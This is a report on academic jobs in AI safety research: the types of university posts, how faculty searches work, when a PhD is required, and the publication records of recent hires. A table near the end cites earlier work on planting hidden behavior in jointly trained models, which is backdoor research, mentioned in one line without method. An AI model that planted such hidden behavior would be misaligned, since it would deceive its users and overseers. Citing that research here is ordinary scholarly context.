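# PhD Requirements for University AI Safety Faculty, and Research Posts Open Without One

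## What kinds of research jobs do universities offer?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Technical researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from behaving in ways nobody wants. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides this work into experiments on existing models and more mathematical work on possible future systems. Policy researchers, whose field is usually called AI governance, study the laws, standards and institutions that could keep the technology in check. Universities hire people for both kinds of work, in jobs ranging from permanent professorships to one-year engineering contracts. The degree and publications an applicant needs depend heavily on the job.

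Computer science departments do most of the technical work. 80,000 Hours names groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley, and adds that much relevant academic work isn't labeled "safety". A professor who studies interpretability (what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) may never use the word. Philosophers work on machine ethics and on what it would mean for an AI system to share human values, and law professors work on liability and regulation. Public policy schools study how governments might oversee the technology. Robert Greer, an associate professor at Texas A&M's school of government with a background in public administration and public finance, now studies AI governance and safety policy, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a roster from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Very few universities have a department of AI safety, so a candidate nearly always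 applies to a department in another field and has to meet its standards.

### The main types of post

The Computing Research Association (CRA) has surveyed computing departments every year since 1974. For most of that time, departments sorted their staff under job titles that had no formal definitions. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* introduced them. The table uses those definitions where they exist. CRA does not define the jobs of engineers and center-funded staff, so for these the table describes common practice at American universities, which varies a good deal.

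| Post | Who pays | Who decides the hire | How long it lasts | Can it become permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track professor | The university, from a department's permanent budget | The department's professors, then the dean and senior administrators | Usually 5–9 years until the tenure review | Yes, through tenure |
| Research scientist | Mostly outside grants | Usually the professor or director who holds the grant, with the university's approval | Typically one year, renewable | Not through tenure, though renewals can continue for many years |
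| Research engineer | Grants, gifts or a center's budget | The head of the lab or center, with the personnel office | A fixed term, or open-ended while the money lasts | Sometimes, as ordinary staff employment |
| Center-funded researcher | One particular gift or grant | The center's director, within university rules | As long as the gift or grant | Rarely, unless the university takes over the salary |
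| Postdoc | The supervisor's grant or a fellowship | The supervising professor | Usually one to three years | No |

A tenure-track professor starts on probation. After some years, senior colleagues review the professor's research, teaching and service (committee work and other duties for the department and the field). The university then either grants tenure, a permanent appointment that it can end only for serious reasons, or lets the person go. In its guide to these roles, CRA (2025) puts research at 40 to 60% of a professor's time, teaching at 20 to 40% and service at 10 to 20%. The department pays the salary but expects the professor to win grants that pay for students and equipment. New professors also get start-up money. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search*, a candidate's account of the 2023–24 hiring season, describes this money as an investment that should bring in larger grants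 before the tenure review. At British universities, a new lecturer usually serves a probation and then holds an open-ended contract, without having to compete for tenure.

Research scientists spend most of their time on research, which CRA puts at 60 to 80%, and do little or no teaching. They typically have no vote in the department. "Research professor" and "research scholar" are other titles for much the same job, and CRA reserves that job for people with a PhD. The *Annual Surveys* by CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel officers, covered 280,128 full-time American faculty. Of these, 171,283 had tenure or were on the tenure track, and only 8,416, or 3%, held research posts off the tenure track.

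That 3% leaves out everyone whom a university classes as staff, and statistics on these staff are limited. The University of South Florida has several research job titles that do not require a doctorate, according to its guidance for departments, *NIH-NSF GSS Reporting*. But the federal survey that the guidance covers, one of the main official counts, includes only researchers who have a doctorate.

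Research engineers write the software, run the experiments and look after the computing systems. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry the projects out. It counts most engineers as contributors. Contributors in empirical work need to be very good programmers, while leads need more theoretical understanding and a better sense of which problems are worth the effort.

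A center-funded post differs from the others only in its funding, and the work can be any of the kinds described above. A center with a five-year gift may hire a scientist, two engineers and a postdoc, and by the fourth year all of them have reason to worry about losing their jobs when the money runs out.

Postdocs are recent PhDs who spend a few years doing research under a senior scholar before they look for a permanent job. The US National Science Foundation's definition, which the University of Texas at San Antonio's *Research Staff* reproduces, requires a doctorate from roughly the last five to seven years and an appointment no longer than that. Whether postdocs count as faculty is unclear even in CRA's guide, which lists them under research faculty in its chart but states in its text that they are not faculty.

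Hiring for posts outside the faculty usually involves fewer people. The *Summary of Search & Waiver Policy* (2015) from UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, required the dean's office, a vice provost and a vice chancellor to approve a plan to recruit a professor. For a non-faculty academic, only the dean's office had to approve the plan, and nobody had to review the pool of applicants. The policy is old and comes from one campus, but this difference is common, and it gives the head of a lab far more say in hiring an engineer than in hiring a professor.

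### How a tenure-track search works

A department at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) must hold a budgeted position and have the provost's approval before it starts a search, under the university's *Procedures for Recruitment of Senate Faculty and Other Permanent Academic Appointments* (2026). It then forms a search committee and writes a recruitment plan with the wording of the advertisement and the criteria for judging applicants. UCSB's one-page chart of the process shows six reviewers signing off on the plan, from the department chair to the director of academic personnel. The advertisement must then run for at least 30 days.

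At UCSB, an administrator called a department analyst does the first screening, marking the applicants who meet the "basic qualifications" in the plan, which are the minimum conditions for consideration. The committee then reads the pool and picks a long list. An applicant who lacks a degree that the committee wrote into those qualifications can therefore be screened out before any professor has looked at the research.

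Computer science hiring committees read a fairly standard set of documents. Rohan Yadav, who went through the 2025–26 season while finishing a PhD at Stanford, lists them in *The Academic Job Search* (2026): a research statement of about three pages, a teaching statement of about two, sometimes a diversity statement, and three to five reference letters, all due between late November and mid-December. Yadav had been a student member of Stanford's hiring committee the year before. When he showed his advisor some promising applications, the advisor read only the letters from people at other institutions who had never supervised the candidate and so had no duty to be kind. Yadav advises that referees should usually be professors, the more senior and better known the better, which is awkward for candidates whose mentors have all worked at companies.

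Video interviews follow, mostly in January and February. Yadav had three, each in a different format, ranging from a recorded 15-minute talk to a half-hour presentation with questions. One university gave notice on a Friday night for an interview on Monday morning. Some departments skip this round. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search* lists UC San Diego, the University of Washington and Georgia Tech among those that went straight to campus invitations in 2023–24. At UCSB, the department chair, the equal opportunity office and the dean must all approve the short list before any campus visits are booked.

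The campus visit takes one or two days. Candidates meet professors one at a time, have lunch or a longer session with graduate students, and go out to dinner. They also give the job talk, a lecture on their research and plans to an audience that mostly works on other topics. Yadav worked intensely on his for nearly three weeks. Berkeley adds an hour-long "vision talk" about future research, for professors only. According to *Hidden Curriculum*, everyone the candidate meets writes a review, including students.

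The department then decides, though departments differ in how much they leave to the search committee. UC Berkeley's *Guidelines for Creating an Effective Faculty Search Process Departmental Policy* (2015), a draft from its equity office, says that committees usually draw up the long list alone. Practice varies more on the short list, where some departments hold a full discussion and even a vote. When the professors meet to consider several finalists, the guidelines recommend that they first ask whether each candidate meets Berkeley's standard for appointment, and only then discuss and vote on the top choice among those who do. At Texas Tech, the dean comes in sooner and helps choose among the candidates the search committee recommends (*Faculty Hiring Workflow Guide*, 2025).

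After a favorable vote, an appointment still needs further review. Between the vote and the formal offer, the department chair negotiates pay and start-up money with the dean on the candidate's behalf. At UCSB, the candidate first gets an informal offer, and the chancellor or executive vice chancellor makes the formal one after the administration has reviewed the case. Stanford's *Faculty Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions* also requires the president to submit recommended appointments to a board of seven full professors from across the university.

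Because so many people can reject a candidate, strong candidates lose for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Yadav saw this happen when two research areas wanted the same slot, or when the professors had already settled on someone else. Six of the 12 universities on his list were not hiring that year, which he attributes to funding uncertainty and the Trump administration's attacks on academia. This is one person's list in one subfield, programming systems, but a department without an open position cannot hire an AI safety researcher either.

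### Peer review, preprints and forum writing

Researchers in this field share their work in three main ways, which committees treat differently. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper, usually anonymously, before a journal or conference accepts it. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv, whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship but do not referee it. Forum writing is research posted on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote but no editor certifies the work.

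In most sciences the best peer-reviewed work appears in journals, but in machine learning it appears at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. These conferences review and publish full papers, so a paper there is a finished publication rather than a summary of a talk. The main reason is speed. Conference reviewers decide within a few months of a fixed deadline, while a journal can take a year or more, by which time the models in the paper may be obsolete. Computer scientists already favored conferences before the present boom, and they continue to because they send their best work where their colleagues will look for it. Philosophers care about journals and books, and American law professors publish in law reviews edited by students, so a publication list that looks strong to one department can look nearly blank to another.

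### Why the question arises in AI safety

In older fields, nearly everyone who does research has a PhD or is studying for one, so hardly anyone would ask whether a professor needs one. Many AI safety researchers have trained outside PhD programs, at companies, through independent work on small grants, and above all through fellowships. A fellowship here means a paid research placement with a mentor, usually lasting ten weeks to five months, that ends with a project rather than a degree.

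The best-documented program is MATS, a nonprofit based in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) reports that it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. This year it began running three cohorts annually. The AI company Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and tells applicants that they need no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September 2026. For policy work, there are three-month placements such as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

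In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek wrote that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026 and that many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rates came from research Zurek had not yet published. The post gives no source for the number of graduates, which may count some people twice because fellows often go from one program to another. MATS was less selective, making offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for summer 2026, according to its post *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Acceptance rates are also low partly because applying is easy. The first MATS form takes an hour or two, while Yadav spent about a month on the statements alone for a faculty application.

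Even so, the numbers are large for the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated the whole workforce at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others. A reader of the post fairly objected that it had probably missed dozens of organizations. But even if the workforce were twice as large, a single year's fellowship graduates would still match it. In Zurek's reading, the field is short of senior researchers who can supervise all these newcomers, and such supervision is a large part of a professor's job.

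Only 20% of respondents to MATS's 2024 alumni survey had a PhD. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% and a master's for another 40%. The survey covered the first four programs, and 72 people replied, a little under half of those eligible. About two thirds of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post. A 2025 MATS survey suggests a more academic output. Roughly two thirds of its 106 respondents had published something since the program, and a third had a paper at a top conference. That survey was voluntary and probably drew the more successful alumni, so its figures are better treated as upper bounds.

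Few of these people seem to be heading for university jobs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a quick analysis of more than 600 alumni's LinkedIn profiles, found that most of those still in the field worked for nonprofits, though its author calls the result only directional. But some of the 129 alumni of Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, have since started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and Max Planck.

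## Does a tenure-track post in AI safety require a PhD?

In practice, nearly every university that advertises a tenure-track post in AI safety or a neighboring subject requires candidates to have a PhD or finish one before the job starts. The clearest exceptions are the University of York, which accepts "equivalent experience" for its lectureships in AI safety, and American law schools, which hire professors with a law degree. The rules that apply to whole universities are looser. American accreditors let universities count other qualifications, and German law, though much stricter, does not make a doctorate compulsory. Most of the pressure to have a PhD comes from departments, which can insist on one because so many of their applicants have one.

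### How universities word the requirement

American adverts differ mainly over when the candidate must have the degree. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists AI safety first among its research areas. Candidates needed a "demonstrated research record" and a PhD in computer science or a related field by September 1, 2026, the day the job started. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) is a wider search that includes AI safety and the interpretability and controllability of AI systems. Irvine expects a doctorate "at the time of hire". Both wordings allow students to apply before they finish their dissertations. Rohan Yadav was still finishing his at Stanford when he applied for faculty jobs.

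UC San Diego will consider people at a slightly earlier stage. For its 2025 search in AI and public policy, *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)*, applicants must have a "PhD or equivalent degree, or advancement to candidacy" in a field such as computer science, economics or public policy when they apply. ("Ladder rank" is the University of California's term for tenured and tenure-track posts.) American PhD students advance to candidacy once they have passed their qualifying exams and have little left to do except the dissertation. Students can therefore qualify while still some way from finishing, but the candidacy clause doesn't help people who never enrolled in a PhD.

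San Diego wants practical data science skills, knowledge of a policy area, and the ability to build partnerships with government and industry. A civil servant who has regulated software for ten years and programs well might fit that description better than most new PhDs, but would probably not get past the first screening without a PhD.

General AI posts follow the same pattern. UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor (tenure track)* (2025), a machine learning search in the same institute, has the same degree clause and adds evidence of "independent scholarly impact" as another basic qualification. The *Jenna and Paul Segal Endowed Professorship of Artificial Intelligence* at Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in California, is open to scholars of AI from any discipline, including the arts, but requires a completed PhD by the time of appointment. Boston University's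 *Tenure-Track Assistant Professor* (2026), a post in human-centered AI, has the strictest wording, listing a PhD among the qualifications "required of all applicants". Read literally, that excludes students who will finish in the spring, though the department probably doesn't intend this.

Adverts that ask for a PhD "or equivalent" can be confusing. The Technical University of Denmark requires "a PhD degree (or equivalent)" for a tenure-track post in AI. This normally means a doctorate from a country that calls it something else, so years of good research without a doctorate wouldn't normally qualify. visasponsor.jobs' *Lecturer Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a University of Bath advert that covers AI security, describes the ideal candidate as holding "a PhD or equivalent" in a relevant discipline and an undergraduate degree "or equivalent experience". It is unclear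 whether Bath would accept experience in place of the doctorate or only in place of the undergraduate degree, so an applicant would have to ask.

The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) is a permanent post in computer science that asks for a "PhD in AI, safety analysis or their combination, or equivalent experience". York probably accepts experience because the research group specializes in safety-critical engineering, which means showing that a system such as an aircraft engine or a car's software is safe enough to use. Many of the best people in that field have spent their careers in companies, and the group has long worked with Rolls-Royce, Jaguar Land Rover and Britain's workplace safety regulator.

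The same history limits who can benefit, because York also requires knowledge of software safety analysis methods, which most alignment researchers have never studied. Someone who came through a fellowship such as MATS and published good work on interpretability would meet York's AI condition but might well fail this one. A year earlier, University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* advertised a gift-funded post that begins with three years as a research fellow and becomes a lectureship in 2028. York used the same degree wording for that post but asked for publications that span AI and safety analysis. So York is more willing to overlook a missing PhD than a missing research record, and a candidate without the degree still has to beat the candidates who have it.

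German universities mostly leave PhD requirements to state law. The University of Würzburg's *University Professorship for Responsible AI* (2026), which covers robustness and mechanistic interpretability, requires an aptitude for research "usually demonstrated by the quality of a doctorate". Saarland University's *W2 t.t. W3 Computer Science*, a 2025 tenure-track search whose topics include human-AI alignment and AI governance, does not specify a degree. The university refers applicants to a section of the state's university law and asks for copies of their degree certificates.

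| Degree condition | University and post | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| PhD required | Boston University, human-centered AI (general AI post) | PhD "required of all applicants" |
| PhD required | DTU, AI (general AI post) | "a PhD degree (or equivalent)" |
| PhD by start date | Binghamton University, AI and society, including AI safety | PhD by September 1, 2026 |
| PhD by start date | UC Irvine, AI, including safety and controllability | Doctoral degree expected "at the time of hire" |
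| PhD by start date | Harvey Mudd College, AI (general AI post) | PhD completed "by the time of appointment" |
| PhD or advancement to candidacy | UC San Diego, AI and public policy | "PhD or equivalent degree, or advancement to candidacy" |
| PhD or advancement to candidacy | UC San Diego, machine learning (general AI post) | The same |
| PhD or equivalent experience | University of York, AI safety, 2026 | PhD "or equivalent experience" |
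| PhD or equivalent experience | University of York, AI safety, 2025 | The same |
| Unclear | University of Bath, AI including AI security, on visasponsor.jobs | "a PhD or equivalent" |
| Set by state law | University of Würzburg, responsible AI | "usually demonstrated by the quality of a doctorate" |
| Set by state law | Saarland University, AI for people and society | No degree named |

Twelve adverts are too few to estimate a percentage, and nobody seems to have surveyed the other adverts. The two of the twelve that clearly accept experience in place of a PhD come from the same research group, which suggests that the practice is unusual.

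### Where the requirement comes from

In the United States, accreditors are an obvious place to look for a PhD requirement, but their standards mostly concern who may teach and are more flexible than many applicants would guess. Accreditors are private bodies that inspect universities. Administrators take their standards seriously because students can get federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions.

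SACSCOC, which accredits universities across much of the South, requires them to justify and document their teachers' qualifications. Degrees are the usual evidence, but the *Resource Manual for The Principles of Accreditation* (2024) also allows for related work experience, professional licenses, awards and peer-reviewed publications, and calls such qualifications especially important in "technology-dependent fields". For universities that choose to define qualifications by credentials, SACSCOC's *Faculty Credentials* (2018) gives a doctorate or other terminal degree (the highest degree usual in a field) as the guideline for teaching graduate courses, and a master's for undergraduate ones. SACSCOC still lets a university argue for someone on other grounds. The rules may soon change, since SACSCOC's *Principles Review* (2026) put a draft revision out for comment in June.

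The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), another large accreditor, goes further. HLC's *Institutional Policies and Procedures for Determining Faculty Qualifications* (2025) sets an ordinary standard of a degree one level above the course, or at the same level in programs that lead to a terminal degree, so someone who teaches PhD students would normally have a PhD. But a university may accept equivalent experience instead, including research and "recognized achievement", though years of classroom teaching are not enough on their own. HLC adds that its requirements are "in no way a mandate" for any personnel decision, so a dean who turns a candidate down can't easily blame HLC.

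A separate accreditor, ABET, reviews individual computing degrees. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* lets a university demonstrate a teacher's competence through education, certifications, professional experience or contributions to the discipline. For graduate courses, it asks for suitable qualifications "by education or experience". Neither rule requires a doctorate. A new accreditor for southern public universities has draft standards that call only for faculty "of appropriate number and qualifications", according to AAUP's *CPHE standards side by side* (2026).

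Individual universities and their departments, rather than the university system, presumably set the degree requirement. Irvine and San Diego belong to the same system and work under the same personnel manual, yet Irvine expects a doctorate at the time of hire while San Diego accepts candidacy at the time of application. At Santa Barbara, the professors on the search committee write the criteria.

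Departments don't explain the requirement in their adverts, but their reasons are easy to guess. A PhD shows that someone has finished a long piece of original research supervised by experts, and it provides academic referees whom committees trust. New professors also have to train PhD students, which is awkward for someone who has never been one. The rule still leaves committees with far more applicants than they can interview, because American universities award roughly 2,000 computing doctorates a year.

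In Germany the requirement has the force of law. Each state has its own university act, and professors are usually civil servants whose appointment must satisfy it. Bavaria's act, which covers Würzburg, is a good example. Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 57 Einstellungsvoraussetzungen für Professorinnen und Professoren*, the text on the state's legal portal, sets four conditions for a university professor:

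- a completed university degree;
- aptitude for teaching;
- a special aptitude for academic work, which a doctorate demonstrates "in der Regel", meaning as a rule;
- additional academic achievements beyond that.

A candidate can meet the fourth condition with a habilitation (a second, larger thesis), a junior professorship, or equivalent achievements, which the law expressly allows to come from outside higher education. For a tenure-track post, the university may also consider what the candidate is likely to achieve later. A strong research record at an AI company could therefore count in full. The third condition is the obstacle, because a doctorate is "in der Regel" (as a rule) how candidates meet it. In German legal drafting, that phrase lets an authority depart from the norm only in unusual cases, so a university would need to explain why this candidate's ability is clear without a doctorate.

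The same phrase appears in the laws of other states, such as Baden-Württemberg (reproduced in Hochschule Pforzheim's *Merkblatt über die Einstellungsvoraussetzungen von Professoren*innen an Hochschulen in Baden-Württemberg*) and North Rhine-Westphalia (the 2014 version, in TH Köln's *Einstellungsvoraussetzungen für Hochschullehrerinnen und Hochschullehrer*). Universities can also add conditions that presuppose the degree. For one tenure-track AI post, the University of Bayreuth wanted no more than four years to have passed since the date on the candidate's doctoral certificate.

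### Who can waive it

The best time to relax the requirement is before the search opens. A department that wants applicants from industry can write "or equivalent experience" into its advert, as York did. Once the advert is out, waiving the requirement for one applicant would be unfair to everyone who read the advert and didn't apply, so the proper course is to rewrite it and reopen the search. Some universities can also appoint a named person without an open search if the dean and the provost agree, which suits a famous candidate with an unusual background.

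A university under SACSCOC then has to justify the choice in writing. At Nicholls State University, a public university in Louisiana, the department head submits a "Faculty Qualification by Exception" form for signature. The university's *SACS Faculty Credential Requirements* (2019) tells department heads to give specific reasons why the person can teach the course, and not to repeat the degrees already on file. Nicholls also wants people with a terminal degree to teach at least a quarter of the course hours in each undergraduate major. One exception in a department of 20 would hardly change that share.

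Such exceptions can be narrow. Stephen F. Austin State University's *SACS qualifications for teaching* ties alternative credentials to particular courses, so an engineer might qualify to teach machine learning but need a fresh justification to teach algorithms. The Texas university must also be ready to show that the person is the best available for the course, given the university's location and the quality of faculty it can attract. That test is reasonable for a part-time instructor in a small town, but it would be harder to meet for a tenure-track post with 300 applicants.

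Accreditors differ in how closely they check teachers' qualifications. SACSCOC has universities submit a roster of teachers and their qualifications, and its reviewers may ask for transcripts. HLC's reviewers look at whether the university has sensible policies and don't have to judge individuals. A Georgia university accredited by SACSCOC could therefore have to write a page justifying a hire that an Ohio university accredited by HLC could make without one.

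In Germany, an expert report can take the place of a doctorate. Hochschule München's *UAS7 Roadshow Mappe 2023* (2023) tells prospective professors that they can show their aptitude for academic work through a report on achievements equal to a doctorate. Hochschule München is a university of applied sciences, a more practical and teaching-centered kind of institution, but Bavarian law applies the same aptitude clause to universities, so in principle Würzburg could accept such a report too. Unlike universities, universities of applied sciences can also appoint someone for outstanding professional work and teaching ability where the subject and the post justify it. Their normal route also requires five years of professional practice, at least three of them outside higher education.

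The university starts all of these procedures. An applicant can't file the exception form or commission the report, so they need a department chair who is keen enough to do the paperwork. It makes sense for a candidate without a doctorate to write to the department before applying. York names a professor for informal enquiries in both its adverts.

### Law, philosophy and public policy

Law schools in the United States have long hired professors without PhDs, and some of those professors now work on AI risk. The standard qualification is the JD, the three-year degree that American lawyers take after college. The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, has a long-standing policy of treating the JD as equal to a PhD for academic jobs. Future professors often practice law or clerk for a judge for a few years, then take a short teaching fellowship in which they write the articles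 that get them hired. Peter Salib, who writes about AI safety and the law at the University of Houston, has a JD and held one of these fellowships at Harvard before Houston appointed him.

The exception is getting narrower. More and more new law professors have a PhD as well as a JD, especially at the highest-ranked schools, where candidates with both degrees set the standard. The exception also applies only to lawyers, so a machine learning researcher with no law degree has little chance of a law professorship, even with good ideas about liability. It is also mainly American, since German law professors almost always have a doctorate and new law lecturers in Britain usually do too.

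Philosophy departments are as strict as computer science departments. Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Philosophy (AI)* requires a PhD in philosophy by the date of appointment, so a doctorate in computer science would not qualify. USC, in a search for a philosopher who could work with machine learning experts, asked for "a Ph.D. or equivalent" by the same point. Philosophy has had famous exceptions, such as the logician Saul Kripke, who was a professor at Princeton with only a bachelor's degree, but he had published important theorems as a teenager.

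Most tenure-track professors at public policy schools have PhDs in economics, political science or public policy. These schools also hire former officials and diplomats, usually under separate titles such as "professor of the practice", which don't lead to tenure. For someone with a background in AI governance and no doctorate, such a title is a more realistic aim than the tenure track.

### Professors in computing without a doctorate

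People who doubt the value of a PhD often cite distinguished computing professors who didn't have one. Tony Hoare, who invented the quicksort algorithm, came from industry to a professorship at Queen's University Belfast in 1968 and moved to Oxford in 1977. Robin Milner, who was a schoolteacher and a programmer before entering academia, joined Edinburgh in 1973 and later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. MIT made Edward Fredkin, a college dropout, a full professor in 1968 and soon put him in charge of its main computing laboratory. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s, became a professor at MIT with a master's degree.

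These careers began when hardly anyone could have had a doctorate in computer science. Purdue opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962. A university that wanted a computer scientist in 1968 had to choose among mathematicians, engineers and people who had learned the subject by building machines. British universities at the time also appointed many lecturers in older subjects who had no PhD.

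AI safety now resembles computing then in that it is young, few universities offer a doctorate in it by name, and much of the expertise sits in companies and nonprofits. This is the best argument for wording like York's, but the supply of candidates with relevant PhDs is different. A department in 1968 could not have filled its posts with PhDs in computer science, while a department today can fill an AI safety post with someone who has a PhD in machine learning and wrote a dissertation on robustness or interpretability.

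Recent cases are fewer and more unusual. Jonathan Zittrain, who has degrees in law and public administration but no PhD, is a professor of computer science at Harvard. He holds that title in addition to a professorship at Harvard Law School, where a JD is the normal qualification. MIT's Media Lab hired the game designer Kevin Slavin, who has a degree in fine art, as an assistant professor in 2013. The lab has always recruited artists and designers, and a doctorate is uncommon in those fields. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai and has a bachelor's degree in philosophy, is an honorary professor at the University of Queensland, but an honorary title is not a tenure-track job. Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, had not finished a doctorate when MIT gave him a professorship in 2016, but his title was professor of the practice.

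None of these people got a computing professorship by applying for an ordinary advertised post and beating candidates who had PhDs. Zittrain already had a chair in another faculty, Slavin joined an unusually eclectic lab, and Howard and Ito received titles outside the tenure system. In technical AI safety, there is no well-known case of someone becoming a professor without a PhD. There may be obscure ones, since nobody keeps a list and universities don't announce that a new colleague lacks a degree. But the field has many able researchers without doctorates, and if the route were open, a few of them would be known for having taken it by now.

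## What publication record do successful candidates have?

People who get tenure-track posts in AI safety usually have a doctorate, several papers at the leading conferences or journals in their field, and a year or more in a postdoc or similar job. No department seems to publish a minimum number of papers for applicants. Reference letters and the university where the candidate took the PhD also matter a lot. In computer science, that university's prestige predicts where someone gets a first professorship better than the number of papers does. Competition has also become tougher, because universities are awarding record numbers of doctorates while many departments have stopped hiring.

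### Recent appointments in AI safety

Nobody keeps a list of AI safety professors, so the ten people below are a convenience sample. Each started a tenure-track post, or its equivalent outside the United States, in 2024 or later, and works on AI safety or a related area such as interpretability, AI security or AI governance. They are in the table because their work is well known, so the sample leans toward strong records. The last column gives one example of a publication from before the appointment, though most of the ten had many more.

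| Researcher | Post | Doctorate | Between doctorate and post | Example of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Bagdasarian | Computer science, UMass Amherst | Cornell | Google | Planting hidden behavior in jointly trained models (AISTATS 2020) |
| Peter Henderson | Computer science and public affairs, Princeton | Stanford, plus a law degree | Little or no gap | Why reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce (AAAI 2018) |
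| Zhijing Jin | Computer science, Toronto | ETH Zurich and Max Planck | Postdoc | Whether language models predict human moral judgments (NeurIPS 2022) |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy, Carnegie Mellon | Toronto | Postdoc, then a post at Edinburgh | Aligning conversational AI with human values (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2023) |
| Noam Kolt | Law and computer science, Hebrew University | Toronto (law) | Little or no gap | Regulating large-scale risks from algorithms (*Washington University Law Review*) |
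| David Krueger | Computer science, Montréal | Montréal | Assistant professor, Cambridge | AI systems that learn the wrong goal (ICML 2022) |
| Aaron Mueller | Computer science, Boston University | Johns Hopkins | Postdoc | Tracing which parts of a language model cause a behavior (ICLR 2025) |
| Tim Rudner | Statistics, Toronto | Oxford | Fellowship, New York University | Measuring how uncertain a neural network is (NeurIPS 2022) |
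| Weiyan Shi | Computer science, Northeastern | Columbia | Postdoc | An AI system that negotiates in the game Diplomacy (*Science*, 2022) |
| Sarah Wiegreffe | Computer science, Maryland | Georgia Tech | Postdoc | Whether a model's "attention" explains its output (EMNLP 2019) |

All ten have a doctorate, and eight held another research job before the appointment. For five of them, it was a postdoc or a similar fellowship. Krueger was already a professor at Cambridge, so Montréal could judge both his student publications and how well he ran a research group.

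The types of publication follow each department's customs. The computer scientists and the statistician have mostly conference papers, Kasirzadeh has a journal article, and Kolt has a law review article.

Only some of this early work would have been called "AI safety". Krueger's paper would have, because it studied systems that stay competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal nobody intended. But Henderson's was about sloppy experimental practice across a subfield, and Wiegreffe's was part of a debate among language-processing researchers. Work on mainstream questions has an advantage in a faculty search because most of the voting professors will come from other areas and can judge it more easily.

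We don't know how many people with equally good papers applied for these jobs and failed, or whether any of the applicants lacked a doctorate.

### What departments and candidates say counts

Departments are more likely to write down what they expect of their own professors than what they expect of applicants. UC San Diego publishes standards for "academic advancement", meaning raises and promotions, for each department, including computer science and engineering. Anyone who proposes a promotion has to explain how the professor's performance meets the standards, which get stricter as a professor advances. Applicants can learn from them what the department will want in a few years, but the standards don't set a threshold for getting hired.

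In 2015, CRA advised departments to judge people on a few of their best publications rather than on the total number. Some committees seem to want to read the work. *My experience on the tenure-track job market* (2026), an account of one candidate's search in statistics and computer science, reports that about half the departments the candidate applied to in the 2025–26 season asked for sample papers. At those departments, an applicant with three excellent papers could do better than one with 20 ordinary ones.

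A department may rule out candidates before comparing their papers, according to Zhengqi Gao, a PhD student at MIT who designs software for electronic and photonic chips. In *My Experience Applying for an ECE Faculty Position in the 2026–27 Cycle* (2026), Gao describes fit as the first hurdle. A department may need to replace someone who has just retired, or a donor may have given money for a particular subject. If the department hired someone in the candidate's area last year, it probably won't hire another.

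For candidates who fit, Gao says the things that matter are research output, recommendation letters and "training pedigree", meaning a PhD from a top group at a top institution. Output includes citations and awards as well as publications. Candidates build all of this up over about five years, and it is fixed by the time they apply. Interviews also matter, though Gao describes the final choice as largely random. A professor the candidate has never met may push hard for the appointment, and another may oppose it because they see a future rival.

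Fit is a particular problem in AI safety, because an interpretability researcher usually applies as a machine learning specialist and competes with everyone else in that field. But *Fall Jobs Post 2025* (2025), a yearly forecast on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, expected departments to be most interested in AI, data science and cybersecurity. It advised theorists to connect their research to one of these areas, or at least to offer to teach in them. AI safety researchers who work on language models or security can easily make that connection.

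Accounts differ on how much it helps to be known in advance. Gao contacted nobody before applying and still got video interviews at several top universities. Gao thinks emailing a professor only helps to make sure the committee sees the application, which a degree from a famous university, a best-paper award or a well-known referee will do anyway. According to *The Academic Job Search*, the advisors of Yadav, the Stanford candidate, arranged a tour of talks at several universities in the third year of Yadav's PhD. Yadav couldn't tell whether the talks led to interviews, but found it easier to talk to professors who were already acquaintances.

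These views are compatible because both candidates came from well-known departments. Someone from a less famous university, or from none, needs an introduction more and has fewer people to provide one. The same is true of recommendation letters. Yadav's advisor most valued the independent letter, which is meant to come from outside the candidate's circle. Yadav still found its writer through the PhD, by asking Saman Amarasinghe, who had supervised one of Yadav's advisors.

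The statements that candidates write about their research and teaching may matter less than their record, and even a brilliant research statement probably can't make up for missing papers. *My experience on the tenure-track job market* describes its author's decision to apply in late August, about 20 days before the first deadline. Some applications went out "half-baked", but the search still led to campus visits and an offer. The author already had papers and referees who knew them, and recommends that others start in May.

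None of these three candidates works on AI safety, and all of them reached campus interviews. Accounts from people who applied to 50 departments and heard nothing are much rarer and might give a different picture of what counts.

### How much the PhD department matters

*Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) provides much better evidence on pedigree than three people's impressions. It covers how computer science departments in the United States and Canada hired assistant professors between 1970 and 2011. Its main subject is whether women had a fair chance, but answering that required measuring the other factors that affect hiring.

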